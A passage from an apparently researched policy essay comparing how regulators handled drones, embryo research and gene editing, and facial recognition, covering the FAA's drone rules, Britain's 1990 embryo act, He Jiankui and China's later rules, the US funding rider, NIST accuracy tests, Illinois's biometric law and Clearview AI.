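People who flew for fun faced almost no rules. Section 336 of the same act barred the FAA from writing new rules for model aircraft that followed a national club's safety guidelines. An estate agent needed an exemption to photograph a house with a drone, while a neighbour could fly the same drone over the same house as a hobby. Reports of unsafe flights rose from three in February and March 2014 to 97 in the same months of 2015, though the FAA thought greater awareness explained some of the increase.

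In October 2015, with Christmas sales approaching, the Transportation Department set up a task force on drone registration. The FAA skipped the usual public-comment stage and opened an online registry on 21 December, requiring anyone with a drone heavier than 0.55 pounds (250 g) to sign up. After a year, the registry held more than 616,000 owners and drones, according to DRONELIFE's *Nearly 23,000 Drone Pilots Certified So Far in 2016* (2016).

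John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Taylor v. Huerta* that requiring hobbyists to register violated Section 336. Congress restored the requirement that December and repealed Section 336 in October 2018.

The FAA had gone from a task force to a working registry in about two months, so it could move quickly when its leaders treated something as urgent. It lost in court because Congress had restricted its authority over model aircraft in 2012, when they were mostly flown by club members at flying fields. This was a drawback of legislating early, since Congress protected a hobby with a good safety record before the hobby changed.

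### Part 107

Part 107, the general rule for small commercial drones, took far longer. The FAA had planned to publish a proposal in 2011 but did so only in February 2015. After reviewing more than 4,500 comments, it released the final rule on 21 June 2016, almost two years after the statutory deadline, and the rule took effect on 29 August. The FAA spent three of the four and a half years between the act and the rule taking effect on producing the proposal.

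FAA officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that privacy concerns were the main cause of the later delay. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and its allies had petitioned the FAA for privacy rules ten days after the president signed the act. But GAO pointed out in 2012 that no federal agency had a statutory duty to regulate drone privacy across the government. The FAA considered privacy rules outside its safety mission, so even after the delay, Part 107 contained none.

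The rule was simple. Operators had to pass a knowledge test, keep the drone in sight, stay below 400 feet in most places and avoid flying over bystanders. Nearly 23,000 people qualified in the first four months, whereas the FAA had granted about 5,500 exemptions in the previous two years. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one exemption could cover a company with several pilots, but the gap suggests that the old system had held back considerable demand. The FAA had badly underestimated that demand, forecasting in 2014 that about 7,500 drones would be active within five years.

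### Remote ID and Part 108

Remote ID is a kind of electronic number plate for drones. The drone broadcasts its identity, its position and its operator's location by radio so that police can find the operator. Congress asked for standards in July 2016. The FAA proposed a rule in December 2019 and issued the final version about a year later, then postponed enforcement until March 2024 because pilots were struggling to buy the add-on transmitters. The proposal would also have required most drones to send their data over the internet, but the FAA dropped that part after tens of thousands of public comments. Drone companies later told GAO that a broadcast signal alone could not support more advanced flights, according to its *Transforming Aviation* (2026).

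Part 108 is the planned rule for those flights, in which drones travel beyond the operator's sight. Package delivery and long pipeline inspections depend on it. The FAA began work on the rule in 2021 and received an advisory committee's recommendations in March 2022. In May 2024 Congress ordered a proposal within four months and a final rule within sixteen months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly eleven months late. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline.

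| Measure | Work began | Took effect | Time taken | Main reason for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 333 exemptions | February 2012 | September 2014 | 2.6 years | Case-by-case procedure |
| Hobbyist registry | October 2015 | December 2015 | 2 months | Christmas sales; no comment stage |
| Part 107 | February 2012 | August 2016 | 4.5 years | Slow drafting, privacy dispute |
| Remote ID | July 2016 | March 2024 | 7.7 years | Dispute over design, equipment shortages |
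| Part 108 | 2021 | Pending in December 2026 | Over 5 years | Collision avoidance, right of way |

The delay to Part 108 is easier to defend than the delay to Part 107, because the technical problem is hard and the FAA has been learning about it. Many small aircraft, gliders and crop dusters do not broadcast their position, so a drone may not detect them. The FAA's proposal would make these aircraft give way to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. Private pilots have obvious reasons to object, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this point.

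In the meantime, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight by December 2025. Companies using some of these waivers to deliver packages around Dallas have supplied data on how operators can coordinate their traffic. Delay is useful when it produces this kind of learning. But GAO found no clear milestones in the FAA's plans for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, even though auditors had already named collision avoidance as an obstacle in 2008.

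### Who paid for the delay

Slow government had helped the ridesharing companies, but it held back drone companies, which could not legally do business until there was a rule. An industry group estimated in 2013 that full integration would be worth $13.6 billion in its first three years. That estimate comes from lobbyists and assumes that every kind of flight becomes possible, so it is best read as a ceiling. There was still a real loss, as Amazon tested delivery drones abroad and one US test site kept a range in Iceland, where approval could take ten days instead of more than ninety.

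Some of the people harmed by the delay never knew it, which is Thierer's complaint about precaution. Japanese farmers had used unmanned aircraft on their crops since the 1980s. In 2015 the University of California, Davis, was still testing a Yamaha unmanned helicopter over a vineyard, where the company said it could spray up to twelve times as much ground per hour as ordinary methods.

The ban did protect the public's ability to regulate later. Few companies could build a business around drones before 2016, so there was no fleet of 80,000 commercial aircraft that the FAA would have to remove. A late rule could still prevent most of the harm from commercial flights, and the main harm from delay was the lost service. Caution was reasonable for a drone that might hit an airliner, but much harder to justify for a two-pound camera drone hovering over a roof, where the FAA had foreign rules to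 copy and, after 2014, its own exemptions to learn from.

The ban's legal basis was also weaker than the FAA made it sound. In 2013 the agency fined a man for a commercial drone flight, but a judge threw the case out in 2014, ruling that a model aircraft was not an "aircraft" under FAA rules. A review board reversed him that November. In the months between the two rulings, it was unclear whether the FAA could legally stop small commercial drones, and a finished rule would have settled the question.

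### Gatwick and the missing police powers

Requiring permission to fly a drone does not stop people who fly without it. On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at London's Gatwick Airport reported drones near the runway. The airport closed for most of the next day and a half, which disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Britain had made it illegal five months earlier to fly a drone within a kilometre of an airport, but it lacked a way to find a drone, stop it and identify the pilot.

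Ministers knew that police powers were too weak. In November 2017 they announced a bill that would let officers order pilots to land and seize drone parts, but they had still not brought it to Parliament when the closure happened. The closure prompted the government to widen the no-fly zone around airports to about five kilometres within three months, but the police powers did not become law until April 2021. Because the government had chosen a remedy before the incident and then delayed it, this is a clearer case of squandered time than anything the FAA did.

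Still, the bill might not have prevented the disruption at Gatwick. Police never found out who was responsible and acknowledged that some sightings may have been of their own drones. Police can order a pilot to land only if they can find the pilot, so detection equipment at the airport would probably have helped more than the bill.

In the United States, the FAA spent years approving estate agents' camera drones while most police forces had no lawful way to stop a dangerous drone. Federal law counts a drone as an aircraft, so a local officer who shot one down or jammed its signal risked committing a federal crime. Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments power to disable threatening drones in October 2018, but did not extend it to trained state and local police until December 2025. Jamming near an airport can also interfere with equipment that other aircraft rely on. GAO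 found that the FAA acknowledged such side effects on its other drone programmes but had not said how it would assess them.

### Rules by risk in Europe and Rwanda

The European Union sorted drone flights by risk instead of by whether anyone was paid. Its aviation safety agency proposed three categories in March 2015, a month after the FAA's draft of Part 107. "Open" flights need no prior approval if the drone is light, flies low and stays in sight. "Specific" flights, including many beyond the operator's sight, need a risk assessment and usually an authorisation. "Certified" flights carry risks close to those of crewed aviation and face similar requirements. The EU adopted the rules in 2019 and applied them from the end of 2020.

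The EU's single framework came four years after the FAA finished Part 107. Its advantage is that it already provides for flights beyond the operator's sight, while the United States is still writing a separate rule for them. The difference is smaller in practice, because many operators in the EU's specific category still apply individually, much as American companies do for waivers.

Rwanda allowed more ambitious drone flights than the United States did, with far fewer resources. It issued drone regulations in April 2016, and that October Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to rural hospitals there. Part 107 had taken effect in the United States two months earlier, and its line-of-sight requirement ruled out such flights without a waiver. In 2018 Rwanda adopted performance-based rules, under which the regulator sets the level of safety a mission must meet and the operator shows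 how it will meet it. The regulator doesn't have to prescribe particular aircraft or technology, so it can approve a new design without rewriting the rules.

Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) studied 12,733 orders for blood products at 20 Rwandan health facilities. Drone deliveries averaged about 50 minutes and were at least 79 minutes faster than deliveries by road. A year after the drones arrived, the hospitals were throwing away about 67 per cent less expired blood. The study compared deliveries before and after the change and did not assign drones at random, so better stock management might explain part of the drop in waste, but the time saved is hard to attribute to anything except the drones. Zipline did not receive the FAA's certificate to operate as a drone airline until June 2022.

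Rwanda had an easier problem because its government was both regulator and main customer, and few other aircraft shared the sky with the drones. The FAA had to protect some 230,000 private and business aircraft as well as the airlines. That justifies a stricter collision-avoidance standard over Dallas than over rural Rwanda, but much of the United States is empty farmland. The FAA could have opened quiet areas to such flights under a general rule years ago and required waivers only in crowded ones.

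## Embryo research and gene editing in Britain, China and the United States

Taxi and aviation regulators broadly agreed on which harms they wanted to prevent, but people disagree about whether research on human embryos is itself a harm. The dispute became practical when in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory dish and transfer an embryo to the womb, gave scientists embryos they could study, test and eventually edit. Britain argued about embryo research for years before it passed a law that still governs new techniques. China banned pregnancies with genetically altered embryos long before anyone could edit one reliably, and a Chinese scientist broke the ban in 2018.

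### Britain from 1978 to 1990

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978. IVF spread slowly at first. Brown's sister, born four years later, is said to have been the fortieth IVF child in the world, according to *The beginning of becoming a human*.

In July 1982 the British government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, its brief was to consider "recent and potential developments", so the members had to think about techniques that did not yet exist. They took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. In July 1984 they recommended that a statutory body license fertility treatment and embryo research, and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days be a criminal offence. Seven of the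 sixteen members opposed letting scientists create embryos for research.

Most of the peers and MPs who spoke about the report that autumn firmly opposed embryo research, according to Theodosiou and Johnson's *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (2011). One peer called it "murder in a moral sense". The minister responsible worried about pressure for a moratorium and hoped the scientists would quickly regulate themselves. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which approved and inspected research projects but had no legal power to stop them.

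Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. In February 1985 it passed its second reading by 238 votes to 66, but it later ran out of parliamentary time.

The bill nearly became law, and this changed what scientists worked on. Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, whose research at Cambridge the bill would have stopped, had begun lobbying MPs in late 1984. They and their allies stressed preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test embryos for an inherited disease and transfer only the healthy ones. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 per cent when interviewers mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. Powell approved of PGD, which lost him some anti-abortion allies, but he demanded to see actual projects. Scientists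 had done hardly any work on PGD in humans before then, but the work grew rapidly in 1986. Theodosiou and Johnson think the political challenge was a large part of the reason, and the timing supports them, though better DNA tests arrived in the same year.

A team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first PGD pregnancies in April 1990. Five days later, in the decisive vote, MPs backed regulated embryo research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and its regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has recorded every licensed treatment since August 1991.

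Britain took twelve years to respond, four for officials to set up an inquiry and eight more for Parliament to legislate, which was longer than American regulators needed for small drones. But there were few IVF laboratories, and the voluntary authority monitored them. The delay also gave MPs time to learn whether embryo research would help anyone, which they could only guess at in 1985 but knew by 1990. If Parliament had legislated in the first months after the Warnock report, it would probably have passed something close to Powell's ban.

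Whether that makes the delay a success depends on a moral question that waiting could not settle. To someone who thinks an embryo has the moral standing of a person, each year of voluntary licensing allowed more killing, and the 1990 Act made that permission permanent. Such critics still consider the British rules far too permissive, especially because scientists may create embryos for research, which many European countries forbid. They and the scientists disagree about the size of the harm in the earlier arithmetic, so no evidence about side effects or cures would bring them to the same verdict.

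### The 14-day limit

The Act forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as present no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed. The streak is a faint line of cells that marks the future body's axis. Until about the time it appears, an embryo can still split into twins and has no trace of a nervous system. Because no licence can authorise work past this limit, breaking it carries up to ten years in prison. Unlicensed research within the limit carries up to two years.

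Both opponents and supporters of embryo research have attacked the 14-day limit as arbitrary. Opponents argue that development is continuous, so nothing that happens on the fifteenth day can turn a thing into a person. Many scientists agree that development is continuous, but they want the limit extended so they can study the third and fourth weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin.

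For decades the 14-day limit did not restrict researchers in practice, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive that long in the laboratory. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments because of the rule. The main international society of stem-cell scientists dropped the limit from its list of prohibitions in 2021, and in 2024 the HFEA proposed extending it to 28 days, which would require a change in the law.

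The 14-day limit is arbitrary, but that is a weak objection. Warnock's committee knew that development was gradual and wanted a precise line to reassure the public, and an inspector can count days more easily than she can judge moral status. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* raises the better objection that the evidence was never published, so nobody outside the committee can tell how it shaped the recommendations. Scientists are now asking for 28 days, and the public has no record of how the committee weighed conflicting views the first time.

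### New techniques under the 1990 Act

The Act forbids work on embryos without a licence from the HFEA, so scientists with a new technique have to apply to an existing regulator. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos donated by IVF patients. The HFEA approved the request by February 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *CRISPR Gene Editing Research in Embryos Generates Scientific and Ethics Debate* describes the purpose as finding out what particular genes do in early development. The embryos could not be implanted in a womb, and Parliament did not have to act.

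Mitochondrial donation was harder, because its purpose is to produce children. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a few genes of their own, and a mother with faulty mitochondrial genes can pass on fatal disease. Doctors can move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. According to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*, scientists first developed this kind of transfer in mouse embryos in the 1980s, before anyone had linked faulty mitochondrial genes to disease.

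In 2008 Parliament banned implanting any embryo with altered DNA, but let ministers make an exception for mitochondrial disease by regulation. The fertility regulator, the HFEA, then commissioned scientific reviews and consulted the public. MPs approved the exception in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the HFEA granted the first clinic licence in 2017. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born after the treatment. Parliament had prepared well for the 2015 vote by setting out, seven years earlier, who could lift the ban and for what purpose.

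The 1990 Act also failed to anticipate cloning. It defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, so in November 2001 a court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the law. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. When a committee of MPs reviewed the Act in the 2000s, its chair said that the law and the HFEA were "struggling to come to terms with advances in technology", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*. The committee still found the Act's foundations sound. Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, goes further and calls the Warnock committee's work a pioneering model for other countries. The cloning episode supports both the criticism and the praise, since the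 Act's definition was out of date but Parliament had a legal framework it could add to within weeks.

### Asilomar and the limits of self-regulation

Scientists elsewhere relied more on self-regulation, modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. In 1974 a group of American biologists had asked colleagues to pause some experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could cause disease or escape. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar to decide how to resume. They agreed on stricter laboratory precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and ruled out the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

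This was close to Collingridge's advice for handling uncertainty, since the rules were quick to write and easy to relax. But nearly everyone at the meeting was a scientist, and the organisers kept the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT and gave the question to a board of local residents, who studied it for months and recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. Their work suggests that the subject was not too technical for outsiders, which is the usual defence for leaving them out.

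CRISPR raised the subject that Asilomar had left out. In 2012 researchers showed that they could programme this system, taken from bacteria, to cut DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first edited human embryos. They had tried to correct a gene behind a fatal blood disorder but failed in most of the embryos, as the Genetic Literacy Project notes, and they implanted none.

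That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. The academies could not enforce this, but the Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) predicted that scientists almost everywhere would comply, as they had after 1975.

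In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so editing exposed the girls to risks for little benefit. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. Several American scientists later acknowledged that He had told them about his plans.

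The comparison with 1975 left out funding. Most American gene-splicing laboratories then depended on federal grants, so self-regulation worked with the backing of an agency that could turn a consensus into a rule. CRISPR was cheap, and Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised his own funds and forged his ethics approval.

### China's rules before and after He Jiankui

China had already set limits on embryo editing. Guidelines from 2003 let scientists alter embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days but prohibited implanting them, and separate standards for fertility clinics banned genetic manipulation for reproduction. The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains why these rules had little force. The guidelines contained no penalties, the largest fine for a clinic was trivial, the criminal code had no applicable offence, and researchers' own institutions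 ran the ethics committees that reviewed their projects.

| Rule | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility-clinic measures | 2001 | Fine of 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) |
| Stem-cell ethics guidelines | 2003 | None |
| Amended criminal law | March 2021 | Seven years in prison |
| State Council Order 818 | May 2026 | Hospital: 10 million yuan, or 20 times illegal gains; individuals: lifetime ban from such research |

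Prosecutors therefore charged He with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, asks how the state could have framed the case if He and his team had been medical providers.

The health ministry published draft rules three months after He's announcement, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *China tightens gene-editing regulations in wake of CRISPR baby scandal* (2019). The criminal law followed two years later and made implanting edited or cloned embryos an offence, but classed it as illegal medical practice. In 2024, an ethics guideline ruled out all clinical research on heritable editing, Wei reported in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* (2024).

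Oversight of privately funded research was still a gap. Times Higher Education's *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'* quoted a researcher, Dr Zhang, who warned that nobody clearly oversaw gene editing paid for by companies, philanthropists or crowdfunding, as He Jiankui's had been. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (Order 818, 2025) appears to close most of this gap. It covers any research in China that alters an embryo and then implants it, whoever pays. Only top-grade hospitals may run clinical research on new biomedical techniques, and they must show where the money came from, register each project with the health ministry and keep records permanently if the work produces children. Inspectors may enter the premises, and people who report violations can receive rewards.

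Those last powers matter more than the size of the fines. He Jiankui hid his work, and a longer sentence may not deter a man who expects to become famous for a scientific first. If hospitals must register each trial, officials have a chance to notice one that is missing from the register.

China's government had thus settled on a rule fifteen years before the first gene-edited babies were born in 2018, but had not built the means to enforce it. It had plenty of warning, since researchers at a Chinese university edited the first human embryos in 2015. Criminal penalties could have been ready well before 2018. The delay left three children with edited genes whose long-term effects nobody knows.

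### The American budget rider

The United States moved faster than Britain or China but built less. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, so scientists in Oregon could report in 2017 that they had used CRISPR to correct a heart-disease gene in viable embryos.

In June 2015, two months after the Chinese paper, the House of Representatives added a rider (a clause attached to a bill on another subject) to the spending bill for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Reardon (2015) reported in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*. Congress passed the rider that December and has renewed it in its spending laws since.

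The rider works through the FDA's ordinary procedure. A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product in people must first apply to the agency, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification, and it prevents such applications from taking effect. The FDA therefore cannot approve or reject them, and a company that went ahead with a trial would be breaking the law.

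The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation (Advisory Board, 2019), so Britain and the United States made opposite decisions about the technique in the same year. The FDA had commissioned an expert report on the ethics of the technique, which came out in February 2016, two months after the ban. The report concluded that cautious trials could be acceptable if doctors at first transferred only male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria, but the ban prevented the FDA from acting on this advice. That year a New York doctor announced that a patient had given birth to a boy from an embryo he had transferred in Mexico.

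In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider, and the full committee restored it two weeks later. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports the debate. Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, objected to the rider as a blanket denial that ignored the merits of each case. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who carries a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer, hoped her children might one day avoid passing it on. Jeff Fortenberry, whose daughter had survived multiple heart defects, feared leaving the field to "maverick bioengineers". Sanford Bishop, who had removed the rider, accepted it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy wrote a proper law.

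They have not written one. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the House passed a spending bill for the next fiscal year that again included the rider.

The ban itself is easy to defend with the earlier arithmetic. A mistake in an edited embryo can pass to every later generation, so a late rule may prevent little of the harm. Forbidding editing deprives few couples for now, because most of those at risk can use PGD. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, covering 19 single-gene disorders, that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Acting early still looks right even though there are more such couples elsewhere, perhaps 200 for one blood disorder in India and possibly thousands for sickle cell disease in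 sub-Saharan Africa.

Congress's use of the time is harder to defend. The rider stops the FDA from reviewing data or saying what evidence it would want, and no American inquiry has led to legislation as the Warnock committee did in Britain. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" and given time for public discussion, but that the discussion still had a long way to go. After eleven years, Congress must still renew the ban annually and has not prepared a replacement.

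### Start-ups and the call for a moratorium

Companies began to test that ban in 2025. In August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her company, then called Manhattan Project, wanted to edit embryos openly. Two others, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. Tie's company closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. She then started Origin Genomics, which is testing its technology on cells in New York. The new company aims to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

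The science has improved since He's experiment. Newer tools change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, which causes fewer errors. But editing may alter some of an embryo's cells and miss others, which is known as mosaicism. A doctor can safely remove only a few cells to check, so a clean test does not prove that the rest of the embryo is sound. In a 2020 report, American and British academies wrote that it was hard to imagine a method that could prove this.

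Estimates of how long this will take differ widely. In June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley that with enough money a company could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. In May 2025, three gene-therapy organisations wrote that the research on risks would take much more than a decade. Both have an interest in their answer. Berry was talking to potential backers, and the organisations represent firms whose non-heritable treatments would suffer if a scandal frightened the public.

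The three organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), which asks governments to strengthen their bans and suggests denying careers, money and materials to researchers who defy them. The groups repeated the call in November 2025. Smith and Hunt (2026) made it again in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethical questions. Scientists had also asked for a temporary moratorium in 2019. Getz and Dellaire (2019) explain in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* that the proposal covered pregnancies but not laboratory research.

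A moratorium helps only if somebody uses the time, and the complaint about Asilomar applies here too. Hurlbut argues that individual customers cannot settle the question of editing because it would affect more people than the parents who choose it. Once some parents enhance their children, others will feel obliged to follow. Polls are a poor substitute for proper public consultation. In a 2020 survey of 20 countries, majorities everywhere approved of editing to treat a baby's serious disease, yet majorities in 16 of them called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Dutch researchers have instead tried open-ended public dialogues to find out which values lie behind such answers.

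National bans also don't apply abroad. Berry suggested going to foreign countries, and Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. Tie says Origin Genomics will work only in the United States, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal ban. These laws usually cover only treatments that have passed a first safety trial, and the rider prevents such trials, so the route looks doubtful.

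The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses two of the newer editing methods, and its written licences prohibit any use on the human germline. This restriction applies across borders, and the institute can enforce it against a company that needs its patents, but nonprofit laboratories doing internal research do not need a written licence.

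## Facial recognition and its patchwork of laws

British scientists need a regulator's permission to edit an embryo, but British and American police began searching for people by their faces without asking anyone's permission. Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two such lists are. Phones use it to check whether a face matches the owner's. Police mostly use it to compare an unknown face with a database of known ones, which engineers call one-to-many identification. For years, a US government agency published tests of the software's progress, but for most of that time no legislature tied a rule to the results.

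### What the public tests measured

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards and has no power over the police, tests facial recognition software for two kinds of error. The software can miss a match by failing to return the right person when they are in the database, which may let a suspect go. It can also make a false match by linking photographs of two different people, which can send officers to the wrong person's home.

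NIST ran its one-to-many test in 2010, 2014 and 2018. The 2018 test used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, 2018). Developers never saw the photographs, so they could not tune their programs to them. In 2018, 0.2 per cent of searches failed, compared with 4 per cent in 2014 and 5 per cent in 2010, according to Machine Design's *Facial Recognition Software Improves by a Factor of 20 Since 2014*. FedScoop reported that NIST attributed the improvement to convolutional neural networks, a machine-learning method that the 2014 programs had not used. At least 30 developers had overtaken the best program of late 2013 (NIST, 2020).

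The 0.2 per cent figure is for the best program, searching with good photographs of people who were in the database. If the culprit isn't in the database, a search that always returns the likeliest faces will return only wrong ones. Police can instead set a minimum similarity score, but searches of large databases can still produce many false matches. If each comparison has a chance $f$ of a false match and the database holds $N$ faces, one search produces about $N \times f$ false matches. With 12 million faces and a chance of one in a million, that is about twelve wrong people. Raising the minimum score removes some false matches but also misses more true ones. NIST (2019) found that even when searches succeeded, the scores for at least 5 per cent of images were too low to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide.

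In December 2019 the agency published its first study of how errors differ between demographic groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It tested nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most programs performed unevenly across groups. In one-to-one checks, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Missed matches varied much less. Some programs developed in Asia showed little gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matters. A few of the most accurate one-to-many programs had no measurable gap in false matches. A buyer who read the results could therefore have avoided much of the problem.

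NIST could not compel Amazon, which marketed face-scanning software to American police, to join its test. Amazon stayed out because its cloud service did not fit the test procedure, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

NIST meant its 2019 results "to inform policymakers", according to its announcement, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). By then, many police forces had already adopted the software. Researchers at Georgetown University had estimated in 2016 that American police could search the faces of about half the country's adults. Police had thus rolled the technology out while it was still mediocre, and governments had lost most of the lead time for regulating those searches before the big gains in accuracy.

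In 2022 Virginia eventually passed a law that lets police use only software that has found the right person at least 98 per cent of the time in a NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. This is better than having no standard, but the 98 per cent requirement limits only missed matches, not the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests. The best programs had already met that requirement four years earlier.

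### Illinois and the fingerprint company

Illinois passed its law much earlier because a payment company collapsed. Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had gathered data from customers of Jewel-Osco grocery stores around Chicago (Stiehl and Dirk, 2023). It went bankrupt and stopped its service in March 2008, and a California court approved the sale of its database. Customers could not replace their fingerprints as they could a stolen bank card. In a speech quoted by the employment law firm Littler, Kathleen Ryg, the state representative who presented the bill, told the House that thousands of customers were wondering what would become of their data.

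Both chambers of the Illinois legislature passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act unanimously and without floor debate, when the technology was "mostly the stuff of science fiction", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Court rulings supercharge Illinois’ strongest-in-nation biometric*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* shows that the original bill named Pay By Touch among its reasons. The final text dropped the name and covered any scan of an iris, fingerprint, hand or face. That wording allowed an act prompted partly by grocery payments to reach social media companies a decade later.

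Before scanning someone's face, a company in Illinois must say in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written consent. It may not sell the data. Anyone whose rights it violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any further harm. Facebook, which had suggested names for the faces in users' photographs, settled for $650 million in 2021 and shut the feature down that November. Google settled for $100 million and TikTok for $92 million. In June 2026 a federal judge certified three classes of iPhone users suing Apple over face recognition in its Photos app (Bloomberg Law, *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit*, 2026).

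In 2009 Texas passed a law similar to Illinois's but let only its attorney general sue. The state brought its first case in 2022, against Meta, Facebook's parent company, and won a $1.4 billion settlement two years later. The two laws had nearly the same aim and date, so the Illinois law probably affected companies sooner because it let individuals sue.

The same right made the Illinois law expensive in ways nobody had debated in 2008. Many defendants were ordinary employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that each scan without consent was a separate violation, and the burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. Manufacturers complained that such rulings would drive investment away. In August 2024, eighteen months after the ruling, the legislature limited each person to one payment for repeated scans of the same kind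 and allowed electronic signatures. Congress, by comparison, took 38 years to loosen its ban on food additives. Legislating early was a sound choice here, because consent costs a company little to obtain and the legislature could still fix the penalties later.

The Act exempts state and local government agencies, so it gave no protection against the police.

### Clearview AI

In January 2020 The New York Times revealed that Clearview AI, a small American company, had copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites. Its app let an officer photograph a stranger and find other pictures of that person, with links to the web pages where those pictures appeared. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it in the previous year, mostly without telling the public.

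Governments were also warned in 2011, when Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that his company had built a facial recognition tool and held it back because people could use it in very bad ways. Legislators treated Google's restraint as if it were a rule, but it did not bind smaller companies with less to lose.

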